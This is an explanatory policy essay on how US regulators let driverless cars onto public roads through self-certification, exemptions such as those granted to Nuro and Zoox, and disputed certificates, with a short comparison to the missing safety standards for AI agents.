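# Exemptions, self-certification and voluntary safety reports: how driverless cars were allowed on the road, and what that shows for AI agents

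## How a vehicle gets onto US roads, and why driverless cars did not fit

In the United States, carmakers themselves certify that a new car meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), a set of rules on equipment and performance. No public authority approves the car's safety before it goes on sale, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks compliance afterwards. A maker may not sell a vehicle that falls short of a standard unless NHTSA grants an exemption. Congress created this system in 1966 for cars with human drivers.

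Driverless cars fit this system poorly for two reasons. Some lack equipment that the standards require, such as a brake pedal, and no standard tests the driving itself, which software now does instead of a person. Companies and regulators have coped through exemptions, contested certificates and voluntary safety reports. Their experience is relevant to AI agents, software that acts on a user's behalf, because developers are now releasing these agents with no settled safety standards.

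### The bargain of 1966

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act (Safety Act) made the federal government responsible for writing motor vehicle safety standards and carrying out safety research. The purpose of both, as stated in the U.S. Code's *Title 49* (2022), is to reduce traffic accidents and the resulting deaths and injuries.

In a notice on automated driving, NHTSA (2020) set out the conditions a rule must meet to become a standard. The rule must meet a need for safety, be technologically and economically practicable, and be stated in objective terms. "Objective" means that a tester who duplicates the conditions exactly must get an identical result, and that the verdict must come from measurement rather than opinion. A standard can therefore set a maximum stopping distance, but it can't require that a vehicle "drives sensibly".

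NHTSA usually writes safety standards in response to harm that has already happened. Its staff study crash data to find a problem and estimate its size, look for countermeasures, and then write a performance requirement and a test procedure for it. The resulting standards cover features such as brakes, mirrors, seat belts and airbags. NHTSA estimates that they saved 865,706 lives between 1968 and 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

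On delivery, the maker certifies to the dealer that the vehicle meets every applicable standard, and fixes a permanent label to it. The U.S. Code's *Certification of compliance* (2020) bars anyone from issuing the certificate if, "in exercising reasonable care", they have reason to know that it is false or misleading in a material respect. So a maker cannot plead ignorance of something that a careful maker would have found out. A maker who took proper care and still got it wrong has not broken this duty, but the vehicle still fails the standard and the maker has to fix it. NHTSA has said that makers may certify "by whatever reasonable means they choose". A maker can run NHTSA's own test procedure, or rely on simulation or calculation, and it needs no one's approval first.

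NHTSA acts last, testing vehicles against the standards and following up reports from consumers, dealers, police and manufacturers. It can demand information from a company or obtain a vehicle to examine. A formal investigation generally takes 4 to 18 months, according to the Congressional Research Service, and may end in a recall.

The Safety Act also requires recalls for safety defects, even in vehicles that meet every standard. If a fault creates an unreasonable risk to safety, the maker must notify the owners and remedy it. In effect this bans unreasonably dangerous vehicles without setting a test procedure, and it covers software as well as parts such as brake hoses. In 2020 NHTSA named this power as its means of dealing with risks from the first small driverless deployments. Its weakness is timing, because somebody has to notice the fault, often after something has gone wrong on a public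 road, and then NHTSA has to build a case. With a standard, the maker knows beforehand what it has to show.

### The equipment gap

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do the whole task of driving, at least within a stated operating domain. That domain is the places, speeds, weather and other conditions the developer designed the system for. A company can fit the system to an ordinary car or build a new kind of vehicle around it.

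Zoox built a robotaxi with no brake pedal, since no human drives it, but FMVSS No. 135, on light vehicle brakes, requires one. In August 2025 the company applied for an exemption from parts of eight standards. NHTSA's *Zoox* (2026) lists them: windshield defrosting, windshield wiping, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, interior impact, glazing and occupant crash protection.

Many of these conflicts are almost clerical. Wipers and defrosters exist so that a driver can see out. FMVSS No. 110 requires a placard with tire information on the driver's side, but a driverless car has no driver's side. Other conflicts take more work to resolve. When NHTSA tests a conventional car on a track, a steering machine can turn the wheel instead of a driver. In a car without a wheel, testers would have to get the automated driving system itself to perform the maneuver, which NHTSA expected in 2020 might be harder.

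NHTSA is closing the equipment gap by amending the standards one at a time. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) lists proposals on the gear display, wipers and defrosters in March, the tire placard in April and brakes in June. They followed a research program whose final volume alone covered 23 standards. The brake proposal, for example, would drop the requirement for hand and foot controls only for vehicles that the automated system alone can drive, and would keep the requirements on stopping distance, Just Auto reported. Once the amendments are complete, individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary", according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

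Until then the existing standards remain in force, as NHTSA reminded the industry when it opened an inquiry into Tesla's Cybercab. A maker whose car has no pedal needs an exemption on one of four legal grounds. The certification disputes over the Cybercab and the Zoox robotaxi are about whether a maker may decide for itself that a rule about human drivers does not apply to its car.

### The driving gap

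Amending the rules on pedals and wipers does not address how well the software drives. A maker could truthfully certify a robotaxi that runs red lights, as long as it had all the equipment the standards require. NHTSA could pursue the software as a defect, but only once it knew about the red lights. In its 2020 notice, NHTSA divided an automated driving system's work into four functions: sensing the surroundings, perception (recognizing what the sensors pick up), planning a path, and controlling steering, power and brakes. No federal standard tests how well a system performs any of them.

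In the notice, NHTSA also explained why it had not yet written a standard. Its staff would have to know which aspect of performance to measure and what level to require, and in 2020 they knew neither. Nobody sold a mature driverless car that they could test, and there was no meaningful road record to show which failures mattered. A standard with the wrong metric might constrain good designs, miss the real dangers and give people "an unreliable sense of security". NHTSA suggested that the Safety Act might prohibit a precautionary standard, since no one had the information to make it practicable and objective.

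This is persuasive about what the law allows, but less so about how to keep people safe in the meantime. If NHTSA can write the rule only once it has data from vehicles on the road, other road users bear the risk until then. The fallback was the defect power, which NHTSA mostly uses after something has gone wrong.

One candidate metric was NHTSA's Instantaneous Safety Metric, from 2017. An analyst takes a snapshot of traffic, computes the paths that the car and its neighbors could physically follow over the next short interval, and counts the combinations that end in a crash. The larger the share, the riskier the moment. Because this takes a lot of computation, a later version called MPrISM considers only the case in which the car under test responds as well as it can and everyone else does the worst thing possible. Both metrics produce a number for one moment in traffic, so someone would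 still have to choose which moments to test and what number is good enough.

Rare situations are the hardest to test for, and NHTSA accepted that a one-time test of a finished vehicle can hardly verify how it handles them. It looked instead to process measures, in which an assessor examines how the company finds and reduces risk during design, for instance under ISO 26262, an industry standard on failures in a vehicle's electronics. Process measures can cover situations that track tests miss, but two assessors of a company's risk management may well disagree, and a federal standard has to give the same result every time. The same tension arose in June 2026, when the United States voted for a United Nations regulation on automated driving. The draft that NHTSA had put out for comment included a safety management system and a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system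 is acceptably safe for a stated use. The vote did not itself create a US standard.

The comment period for the 2020 notice closed in February 2021, and no driving standard followed. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary program for makers, developers and fleet operators. It later withdrew the proposal, citing the comments it had received and its progress on other initiatives. Members of Congress introduced bills on the subject over several sessions, but by July 2026 Congress had passed none that explicitly addressed safety standards for automated vehicles.

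On March 10, 2026, NHTSA announced that it was starting work on performance requirements. The federal agenda of planned rules, on an Office of Management and Budget site, lists the project as a new entry at the "prerule" stage, with an advance notice planned for October 2026. An agency uses an advance notice to collect views before it proposes any text. The 2020 document was also an advance notice, so NHTSA was planning to repeat that step six years later. In September, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) described the project as still in development.

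Some of the reasons from 2020 no longer apply. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and other cities, so there are working systems to study and crashes to analyze. But there is still no agreement on what to measure. The Congressional Research Service found that developers, universities and research institutes had reached no consensus on how to assess the safety of these vehicles.

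In July 2026, NHTSA announced a project called A2SCEND that is supposed to help with this. Its partner is SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of the engineering society SAE International. The project has $5 million and three years to bring experts together, gather data and speed up the first performance standards. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wants tests of "behavioral competencies" that let a maker know "with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. Transport Topics reported that he told an interviewer officials aim to finish before President Trump's term ends. The term ends in January 2029, but three years from the announcement runs to July 2029, so NHTSA must either write the rule before the consortium finishes its work or miss that target. The law firm Sidley called substantive standards for automated operation "a longer-term prospect", which fits these dates.

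### Federal cars, state drivers

NHTSA regulates the safety of vehicles and equipment, while the states control licensing, registration and traffic law. Fischer reports that the Department of Transportation's strategy of September 2026 keeps this division. With a human driver the division is clear, since federal rules cover the vehicle and a state examiner decides whether the person can drive it. In a driverless car the driver is part of the vehicle, and neither level of government has an agreed way to examine its driving. The two jurisdictions overlap, because NHTSA may treat a traffic violation by an automated vehicle as evidence of a defect.

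A company that adds its automated driving system to an ordinary car and keeps the steering wheel and pedals needs no federal exemption. The car has all the equipment the standards require, so its maker can certify it, and no federal standard obliges a human to use the controls. According to the Congressional Research Service, most highly automated vehicles on US roads have taken this route. The company still needs any permission the state requires. In California, for example, 66 companies held permits in July 2020 to test with a safety driver on board, and two of them could also test without one.

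A little perversely, a company can put its driving software on the road with no federal safety review beforehand if the car has a brake pedal, but has to go to NHTSA if it leaves the pedal out. NHTSA's staff will then ask about the software as well as the brakes, as they did with Zoox.

### The same question for AI agents

A general-purpose AI agent uses software tools to pursue goals over many steps, on tasks that nobody fixed in advance. Suppose the manager of a small firm asks one to find a room for a forty-person meeting within a budget. The agent searches the web, emails three venues, compares the replies, books one, pays the deposit with the firm's card and adds the date to everyone's calendar. That afternoon, the manager asks the same agent to repair the firm's online shop.

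Someone has to decide whether an AI agent is safe enough to release, and on what evidence. Under the Safety Act, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. Agents have no settled standard, so a developer has nothing to certify against or seek an exemption from. Driverless cars have a similar gap, because no federal standard covers how well they drive, but the gap for agents is wider. A robotaxi company can write down the conditions its cars will operate in, and police and insurers can count crashes. An agent's developer cannot list every task that customers will give it, and a mistaken payment or a leaked customer file may go unnoticed for months. The difficulties that NHTSA described in 2020 also apply to agents: which behavior to measure, what level to require, and how a second tester could get the same result. Even a perfect record at booking rooms would be weak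 evidence of what the agent might do to an online shop.

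## Exemption requests: what was asked, what was decided and what was checked

NHTSA has twice let a company put driverless vehicles into commercial service although they did not meet every federal standard. Nuro got permission for a small delivery vehicle in February 2020, and Zoox for its robotaxi in July 2026. Two petitions from General Motors and one from Ford ended without a decision. A company that certifies its own car has to show its evidence only if NHTSA asks, but a company that wants an exemption has to submit its evidence up front. The petitions therefore show what NHTSA wants to know when it can require an answer, and where its power to require one ends.

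### Four grounds and a cap

The power to exempt comes from section 30113 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, and NHTSA exercises it under a regulation called Part 555. After a company applies, NHTSA announces the application, invites public comment and publishes a decision with its reasons. It must find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and with the Safety Act. The application must also meet at least one of four grounds, which NHTSA set out again in its notice of July 2026:

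- Hardship: compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a maker that has tried in good faith to comply.
- New safety feature: the exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a safety feature at least as safe as the standard.
- Low emissions: the exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a low-emission vehicle, and would not unreasonably lower that vehicle's safety.
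- Equal overall safety: compliance would prevent the maker from selling a vehicle whose overall safety is at least equal to that of nonexempt vehicles.

NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* lists the limits on numbers and time. A maker can apply on grounds of hardship only if it built no more than 10,000 vehicles in the previous year, and that exemption can last up to three years. An exemption on any other ground lasts at most two years and covers no more than 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months. Developers of driverless vehicles have typically avoided the hardship ground, which requires a good-faith effort to meet the safety standard. A company that chose to build a car without a brake pedal would struggle to show that effort.

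The low-emission ground is looser than the equal-safety ground because it allows some loss of safety, as long as the loss is not unreasonable. Most robotaxis can use it because they are electric, although their emissions have nothing to do with why they lack a pedal. Nuro relied on the low-emission ground, while Zoox sought to show equal overall safety.

The statute refers to selling vehicles, but a robotaxi company usually keeps its cars and sells rides. NHTSA reads "sale" to include leasing a vehicle or running it on public roads for commercial purposes. Under this reading, Zoox can argue that the standards "prevent" it from selling its car, even though it has no plans to transfer ownership. The cars it operates itself also count toward the 2,500 cap.

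The two-year limit applies to building the vehicles, not to running them. A vehicle built under an exemption stays subject to the terms of the grant for its whole life, so a robotaxi built in the last month of the period could carry passengers for years afterwards. To keep building, a company must apply again through the same process. If it files a complete application at least 60 days before the exemption ends, the exemption continues until NHTSA decides. Slow review therefore keeps a first-time applicant from starting, but lets a company that applied for renewal on time continue building.

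### Six petitions, two grants

| Company and vehicle | Filed | Standards at issue | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, Cruise car based on the Chevrolet Bolt | January 2018 | Parts of 16 standards | GM withdrew it in 2020 | More than two years, no decision |
| Nuro, R2X delivery vehicle | October 23, 2018 | Three requirements for low-speed vehicles (No. 500) | NHTSA granted it on February 11, 2020 | 476 days |
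| Ford, self-driving vehicle for ride and delivery services | July 2021 | Rules on controls and displays for a human driver | Ford withdrew it | More than a year, no decision |
| General Motors, Cruise Origin shuttle | February 2022 | Rules on equipment for a human driver, such as mirrors and wipers | GM withdrew it | More than two years, no decision |
| Zoox, robotaxi | August 22, 2025 | Parts of eight standards | NHTSA granted it on July 31, 2026 | 343 days |
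| Robomart, low-speed delivery vehicle | By July 2026 | Parts of No. 500 | Under review at the end of July 2026 | Not yet decided |

NHTSA did not refuse any of these petitions. GM dropped its first one, for a modified Bolt without a steering wheel or pedals, when its subsidiary Cruise moved on to the Origin, a shuttle with facing seats that Cruise designed from the start to have no driver. The petition for the Origin also went undecided. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. In July 2024 GM put the Origin aside in favor of a new Bolt, citing lower costs and the regulatory uncertainty around the Origin's unusual design. Cruise no longer exists as a robotaxi business. It never received the exemption, according to InsideEVs, a news site on electric cars.

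Ford's petition ended because Ford no longer had a product to exempt. Argo AI, which was developing the automated driving system, closed in October 2022 after Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it.

Regulatory delay alone does not explain why all three petitions failed. Ford lost its developer, and GM was dealing with a crash, a suspended permit and an expensive vehicle. GM said delay was a factor in the case of the Origin, and it responded by going back to a car with a steering wheel, which needs no exemption. None of the three petitions showed whether NHTSA would have found the vehicles safe enough.

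### Nuro: no driver and no passengers

Nuro's R2X was an easy first case. The small electric vehicle carried groceries and other goods at up to 25 mph, with nobody on board. Federal rules put vehicles with a top speed between 20 and 25 mph in a separate class. The standard for that class, FMVSS No. 500, requires a short list of equipment and no crash test. The R2X conflicted with only three items on that list: the mirrors, the windshield and the rear-view camera display.

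The R2X carried no people, so it had no driver to use mirrors or a rear-view display and no occupants for a windshield to protect. Any loss of safety from changing or omitting these parts would have affected only people outside the vehicle, and it is hard to see how a missing mirror harms a pedestrian when the vehicle detects pedestrians with its own sensors. NHTSA (2020) granted the petition on the low-emission ground, which required Nuro to show only that the changes would not unreasonably lower the vehicle's safety.

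As conditions of the exemption, NHTSA required Nuro to report information about how the vehicles operated and to reach out to the communities where it meant to run them. The agency had seldom put any terms on an exemption before. It set these conditions once, for the life of the vehicles, which suited a slow vehicle on short delivery routes. For a robotaxi whose maker expects to change the software and add cities every few months, NHTSA would have to either guess at future changes or write terms so tight that the company would soon have to return to the agency.

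### Zoox: how the review went

On August 4, 2025, NHTSA granted Zoox a demonstration exemption, which allowed it to run its vehicles without charging fares. Eighteen days later, Zoox applied for a commercial exemption covering 2,500 vehicles in each of two years. NHTSA (2025) announced the application in a first notice on September 25 but did not yet ask for comments because it wanted more information.

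Collecting that information took 167 of the 343 days. Zoox sent answers to NHTSA's questions in January 2026, followed by an owner's manual, an airbag label, a rescue sheet, an emergency response guide, training material for first responders and a plan for dealing with police. On March 11 NHTSA opened the application to public comment for 30 days. It then took another 112 days to decide. The grant notice fills 14 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The exemption runs from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028 (NHTSA, 2026).

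Zoox got its answer 133 days sooner than Nuro had, though its case was much harder. Its vehicle carries four people, can reach 75 mph and conflicts with parts of eight standards. Three of these, on defrosting (No. 103), wiping (No. 104) and rear visibility (No. 111), exist so that a driver can see. Two others, on interior impact (No. 201) and occupant crash protection (No. 208), protect passengers, but the Zoox conflicts with them may well be just as minor, since the amendments that NHTSA plans for those two standards concern sun visors and warning labels. The remaining three cover lamps (No. 108), glazing (No. 205) and brakes (No. 135).

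### Stopping without a pedal

The brake standard, FMVSS No. 135, best shows how NHTSA judges equal safety because it regulates both equipment and performance. It requires a foot control and sets a maximum stopping distance. In the basic test with cold brakes, a driver presses the pedal with no more than 500 newtons of force, and the car must stop from 100 km/h (62 mph) within 70 meters. This requires an average deceleration of about 5.5 meters per second squared, a little over half the acceleration of gravity.

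Zoox's car has no driver or brake pedal, so it cannot meet the rule about the foot control, but it can still meet the rule about stopping distance. NHTSA has to work out what the pedal was meant to achieve and whether the car achieves it some other way. Testers would ordinarily measure stopping distance from the moment the driver presses the pedal. Without a pedal, the natural starting point is the moment the automated system commands the brakes, and the distances can then be compared directly. NHTSA suggests in its guidance that applicants report the hardest braking the automated system can apply, the shortest distance in which the car can stop from its top operating speed, and any backup brakes.

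Morrison, the head of NHTSA, told Reuters that the systems on the Zoox vehicle "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", according to the trade publication Carrier Management (2026). But he added that NHTSA still wanted assurance that the software would "operate appropriately" on the road.

The qualification covers everything that happens before the brakes come on. At 100 km/h a car travels about 28 meters every second. If the software takes one second too long to recognize a child in the road, the car may still stop within 60 meters once the brakes come on, comfortably inside the limit, but it has already used up 28 meters that it needed. The same thing happens when a human driver is looking at a phone, and no vehicle standard covers that either, but a state has at least tested the driver.

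### What NHTSA said it could not ask

Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes a passage from the decision in which NHTSA notes that no performance requirements exist for an automated system that replaces the human driver. The agency adds that it has "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding on an exemption.

Under the equal-safety ground, NHTSA has to compare the Zoox vehicle with nonexempt vehicles, meaning vehicles that meet all the standards. Those standards set no minimum for driving by software, so a car with a pedal and mirrors could meet them however badly the same system drove it. If NHTSA required good driving from the version without a pedal, it would be asking for more than the law asks of the version with one. On this reading, NHTSA only has to check whether removing the pedal, mirrors and wipers makes the vehicle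 less safe.

The statute refers to the vehicle's "overall" safety level, which in a driverless car could also be read to include the driving. A regulator could then compare how often the robotaxi hurts people with how often ordinary cars do. That would be closer to what most passengers mean by "as safe as", but it would need reliable figures on crashes and miles driven, which are hard to get. NHTSA chose the narrower reading, which is easier to apply and probably easier to defend in court, but it leaves out how safely the car drives, which is what people most want to know about a robotaxi.

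The limit is also less absolute than it sounds. NHTSA still has to find that an exemption is in the public interest, and it may grant one "on terms the Secretary considers appropriate". Both give it a way to consider the driving. In its guidance it suggests that applicants describe, among other things:

- the roads, speeds and weather the system can handle, and how the vehicle reacts when conditions go beyond them;
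- how far the system has already driven, with and without supervision, and every incident that caused death or injury;
- the safety case, and the thresholds the company uses to decide that the system is acceptably safe;
- how many remote assistants are on duty for each vehicle on the road;
- any conditions under which the system may break a traffic law.

This would be a demanding examination if NHTSA required it. Applicants must say which requirements the vehicle fails and how it makes up for them, but NHTSA only "suggests" that they submit the material on driving. They may use that material to argue that their vehicle is equally safe, so a company with a good driving record can offer it as evidence, while one with a poor record can write about stopping distances instead. An applicant that left the material out would risk a slower review and perhaps a refusal on public-interest grounds. Applicants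 therefore have some reason to provide it, but how strong that reason is won't be clear until a company declines.

### Conditions that change by letter

NHTSA addressed how the vehicles drive mostly through the conditions of exemption. The Zoox grant has a permanent term that subjects the vehicles to continuing oversight, which NHTSA exercises through letters called operational authorizations. These set out where and how the vehicles may run. NHTSA issues the first letter with the grant, and the company can start operating at once within its limits. Later letters can add places and capabilities, or tighten the terms if something goes wrong.

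NHTSA's first conditions on Zoox suggest what worried the agency. Carrier Management reported that Zoox must file extra reports on matters such as crashes and inappropriate stops on the road. It must also keep all its remote operators in the United States and publish maps of where the vehicles run, and it may not sell any of them to the public. NHTSA will adjust the conditions according to how the vehicles behave, and Morrison said the agency could "pull the exemption if we see major safety issues". Zoox still needs state and local approval before it can charge fares, which in California means permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission.

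NHTSA may modify or terminate an exemption that no longer serves the public interest and the aims of the Safety Act, or one that it granted based on false or misleading information. Any interested person may petition the agency to do so. Changing an operational authorization should be quicker, since it takes only a new letter.

NHTSA borrowed this method from its demonstration exemption program, which it says has worked well. Between 2016 and 2025 that program covered more than 460 imported driverless vehicles in over 360 projects, or between one and two vehicles per project on average. The agency therefore has decent experience of supervising shuttles on short routes, but that experience is less useful for supervising one company with up to 5,000 robotaxis in several cities, where an official who approves a new area may be approving hundreds of cars at once.

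The method also gives the public less say. The law lets anyone comment on an application. For operational authorizations, NHTSA promises to consult the applicant, with the aim of "not unduly burdening" it, and to place each letter in the docket, the public file on the case. It does not promise another round of comment when a letter allows the vehicles to operate in new conditions, so residents of a city that Zoox enters in 2027 may have no chance to comment on that decision.

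Still, Zoox now answers to NHTSA for its driving in ways that a competitor whose cars have steering wheels does not. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, runs cars that need no exemption, so it has no exemption terms to obey, although it must report crashes and recall defective vehicles like everyone else.

### The rule changes of July 2026

NHTSA published the Zoox decision together with a package of changes to Part 555. One was an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments on it. The old regulation limited exemptions to vehicles built on or after the effective date. NHTSA removed that limit, so the administrator can now decide to cover existing vehicles. The change was immediately useful to Zoox, because the exemption opens the way for its 105 demonstration vehicles to carry paying passengers, according to Axios. After a request from the Alliance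 for Automotive Innovation, an association of carmakers, NHTSA gave the public another 30 days to comment.

The change is sensible if the vehicles are physically the same, because the date a car was built does not affect how dangerous it is. But the change slightly alters incentives. A company can now build a fleet for demonstrations and hope to convert it to commercial use later, and the vehicles will already be on the street when NHTSA rules on the commercial application.

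The other main change is the interim guidance. NHTSA blamed long reviews on having to keep going back to applicants for information and on trying to write fixed terms for systems that kept changing. The guidance addresses the first problem by listing in advance what the staff will want to know, and operational authorizations address the second. NHTSA had announced the new approach in June 2025 and was already using it on Zoox, so the 343 days are an early indication of its speed. NHTSA could still save time on collecting information, which took 167 days. Robomart's petition will be a better test. Its driverless delivery vehicle, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) also lists among the July developments, falls under No. 500, as Nuro's did.

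Individual exemptions may become unnecessary once NHTSA amends the equipment standards. A company in Zoox's position could then certify its own vehicle, with no cap, no public comment and no operational authorization. If NHTSA amends those standards before it adopts a performance standard for driving, it will lose its closest form of supervision over such vehicles and have only its power over defects to replace it. That order looks likely, because several equipment amendments have already been proposed and the driving standard has not.

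### Too slow, or too fast

Carmakers have complained for years about the wait. Shepardson, a Reuters reporter, wrote that NHTSA had spent years reviewing several petitions without acting on them. The agency more or less agrees, and in its July notice it called its traditional approach "inadequate" for deciding on driverless vehicles in good time. GM's second petition is the strongest evidence for the complaint. A company can redesign after a refusal or build after a grant, but it cannot easily plan a factory without a decision.

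The other grievance is the cap of 2,500 vehicles a year. Amazon, which owns Zoox, eventually wants its Californian factory to build up to 10,000 of the vehicles a year, four times what the exemption allows. Congress set the cap, so NHTSA cannot raise it. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised the cap to 25,000 vehicles in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 a year from the third. The Senate never passed a matching bill, and the cap in NHTSA's July 2026 guidance is still 2,500.

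A cap on exempt vehicles limits how many people can be hurt if regulators make a mistake, but this cap is poorly suited to protecting people from bad driving. It applies to each manufacturer separately, so ten companies could have 25,000 exempt vehicles a year between them. It also doesn't cover cars with steering wheels, so any number of those can run the same software. The cap does limit the harm if NHTSA has misjudged a missing pedal or an unusual seating plan, which is presumably what Congress had in mind when exemptions were for unusual cars with human drivers. It also limits how many miles the exempt vehicles drive, which reduces the evidence that could justify a larger fleet.

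Safety groups think the agency is going too fast. Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told Axios that she saw "a finger on the scale toward the mass deployment of autonomous vehicles" and that there was no evidence yet that they were safe. Her colleague Peter Kurdock criticized the application itself, saying that "there really was no data behind the promises" (Funk and O'Neil, *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light*, 2026). Transport unions also opposed the petition, arguing that Zoox must meet national safety standards (Transportation Trades Department, *Zoox Must Adhere to National Roadway Safety Standards*, 2026).

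Kurdock's charge is partly fair. Judging by their titles, most documents in the public file cover how people should deal with the vehicle, such as the owner's manual and the rescue sheet, and none obviously covers crash rates or driving tests. But Zoox asked NHTSA to keep parts of its application, appendices and answers confidential, and the public file contains only redacted versions. NHTSA's staff could see whether Zoox had supplied good data, but outsiders could not, and the data may be thin. The missing data matters less for the equipment, because stopping distance is easy to measure and Zoox would be foolish to misstate it. On the driving, NHTSA acknowledged in its decision the gap that Kurdock describes.

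Morrison's reply is that the agency monitors the vehicles after it allows them on the road. He told Funk and O'Neil that when robotaxis passed school buses or got in the way of first responders, NHTSA opened inquiries, and recalls followed. When the agency sees unsafe behavior, he said, "we jump on that really quickly". That fairly describes the agency's job as the law defines it, but it doesn't answer Chase, who was asking for evidence before deployment.

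The petition's supporters included the R Street Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, along with cyclists, disability rights groups, conservative women's groups and some road safety organizations, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). Reason, a libertarian magazine, generally likes deregulation, but it worried that if NHTSA learns what a good robotaxi looks like from one company, the rules that follow may fit that company best. Neither the carmakers nor the safety groups had emphasized this concern. Zoox is the first robotaxi company to get this kind of exemption, and NHTSA has said that its oversight will evolve as Zoox's technology advances. NHTSA told the magazine that its new standards would be "technology neutral". The conditions in an operational authorization are tailored to one manufacturer by design, so to keep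 that promise NHTSA will have to avoid applying Zoox's terms to every company.

### How far the decisions can serve as evidence

An exemption decision is good evidence of what a regulator asked for and what it was willing to accept. Unlike with self-certification, outsiders can see the application, at least in redacted form, dispute it in writing and read the agency's reasons. The Zoox file shows quite exactly which parts of which standards the vehicle does not meet, the legal theory NHTSA used to excuse it, and what Zoox must report.

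NHTSA made no findings on the withdrawn petitions, so they don't show whether the three vehicles were safe. The two grants contain findings about mirrors, windshields and stopping distances, but readers can easily mistake "as safe as a compliant vehicle" for a judgment on the safety of the whole ride. In the same month that NHTSA reached that conclusion about the Zoox robotaxi, the company recalled all 105 of them because the software might not detect heavy smoke. The recall didn't contradict the finding, because no federal standard requires a car to detect smoke.

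## Self-certification put to the test: Zoox and the Tesla Cybercab

Before Zoox asked for an exemption, it tried to do without one by certifying in July 2022 that its robotaxi, which has no brake pedal, met every applicable federal safety standard. Tesla later did the same for the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, and began selling rides in it in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. NHTSA responded to each company with an audit query, which examines how a company reached its certification rather than a suspected defect.

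Both disputes depend on what "applicable" means. The Safety Act forbids a manufacturer to sell a car, or put it into commerce, unless the car complies with all applicable standards. Under FMVSS No. 135, the service brakes, used for ordinary driving, "shall be activated by means of a foot control". A company whose car has no brake pedal can accept that the car breaks this rule and ask for an exemption, or it can argue that the rule concerns cars with human drivers and is "inapplicable" to its own, so the car meets every standard that applies. If the company can decide this for itself, it avoids the cap and the public review that come with an exemption.

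### What NHTSA told Google in 2016

In November 2015, Google asked NHTSA how the safety standards applied to a car it was developing that only software could drive. Google wanted to leave out the steering wheel and pedals because passengers might use them to override the software. Chris Urmson, who led the project, suggested three ways to read the standards. NHTSA could decide that the word "driver" had no meaning for such a car and that the provisions mentioning a driver did not apply. It could count the self-driving system as the driver. Or it could treat the left front seat as the driver's position, even if the person sitting there could control nothing.

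In its reply to Google of February 4, 2016, NHTSA (2016) treated the self-driving system as the car's driver. The agency's regulations define a driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering controls, but no occupant of Google's car could steer it. NHTSA decided that it made more sense to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever)" drives the car. Anthony Foxx, then secretary of transportation, called this significant but added that "the burden remains on self-driving car manufacturers" to prove that they meet the standards, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016).

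Naming the driver still left NHTSA to determine whether a computer could satisfy a rule written for a person, and whether the agency had any way to test compliance.

| Rule | What it asks for | NHTSA's answer to Google |
|---|---|---|
| Tire placard (No. 110) | A placard on the driver's side | Google may put it on the left side |
| Seats (No. 207) | A seat for the driver | The system needs no seat |
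| Controls (No. 101) | Controls that a belted driver can operate | The system may operate them, but NHTSA cannot test this |
| Rear visibility (No. 111) | Mirrors and a rear-view image for the driver | The view may go to the system, but NHTSA cannot test this |
| Wipers (No. 104) | A wiped area measured from the driver's seat | Google cannot certify to this as written |
| Turn signals (No. 108) | A manual control that cancels the signal | Needs a new rule or an exemption |
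| Stability control (No. 126) | Tests that measure the angle of the steering wheel | Needs a new rule or an exemption |
| Service brakes (No. 135) | A foot control | Needs a new rule or an exemption |

Google argued that its system could apply the brakes electronically and meet every stopping requirement in the standard. NHTSA replied that this "does not, however, overcome the plain language" of the rule. An interpretation can clarify a regulation but cannot contradict it, so the agency would have to amend the standard. In the meantime, Google could petition for an exemption.

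The rules on controls and rear visibility are less clear. NHTSA agreed that the view behind the car could be provided to the driving system instead of a person. But it had no test of whether sensors inform a computer as well as mirrors inform a human, and without one it would not interpret the car as compliant. NHTSA did not say that a certification by Google on this reading would be false, but wrote that it would have no way to confirm that it was valid. A manufacturer therefore has some room to certify, because it does not have to wait for a government test first.

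NHTSA also wrote that some requirements might be unnecessary in a car without a human driver, although Google had not yet shown this. It limited the letter to the facts of Google's design and reserved the right to change or revoke it.

### Zoox's 37 months under a certificate

NHTSA opened Audit Query 23-001 into Zoox's certification in March 2023, eight months after the company certified its vehicles. The best public account of the dispute is Zoox's letter of June 5, 2025, *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114*. Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicles "in good faith under a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards. It pointed out that NHTSA had already accepted that a car need not have a driver's seat or certain manual controls, which is roughly what the agency had told Google. Zoox thought this made the remaining requirements ambiguous, and that NHTSA could clarify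 them with a new interpretation. By Zoox's account, NHTSA held that a driverless car still needs hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors, and that only an exemption could excuse their absence.

Zoox had a fair point about mirrors, because NHTSA's own letter had been ambiguous about them. Its argument about the pedal was much weaker, because NHTSA had said in 2016 that the plain language of the rule settled the question.

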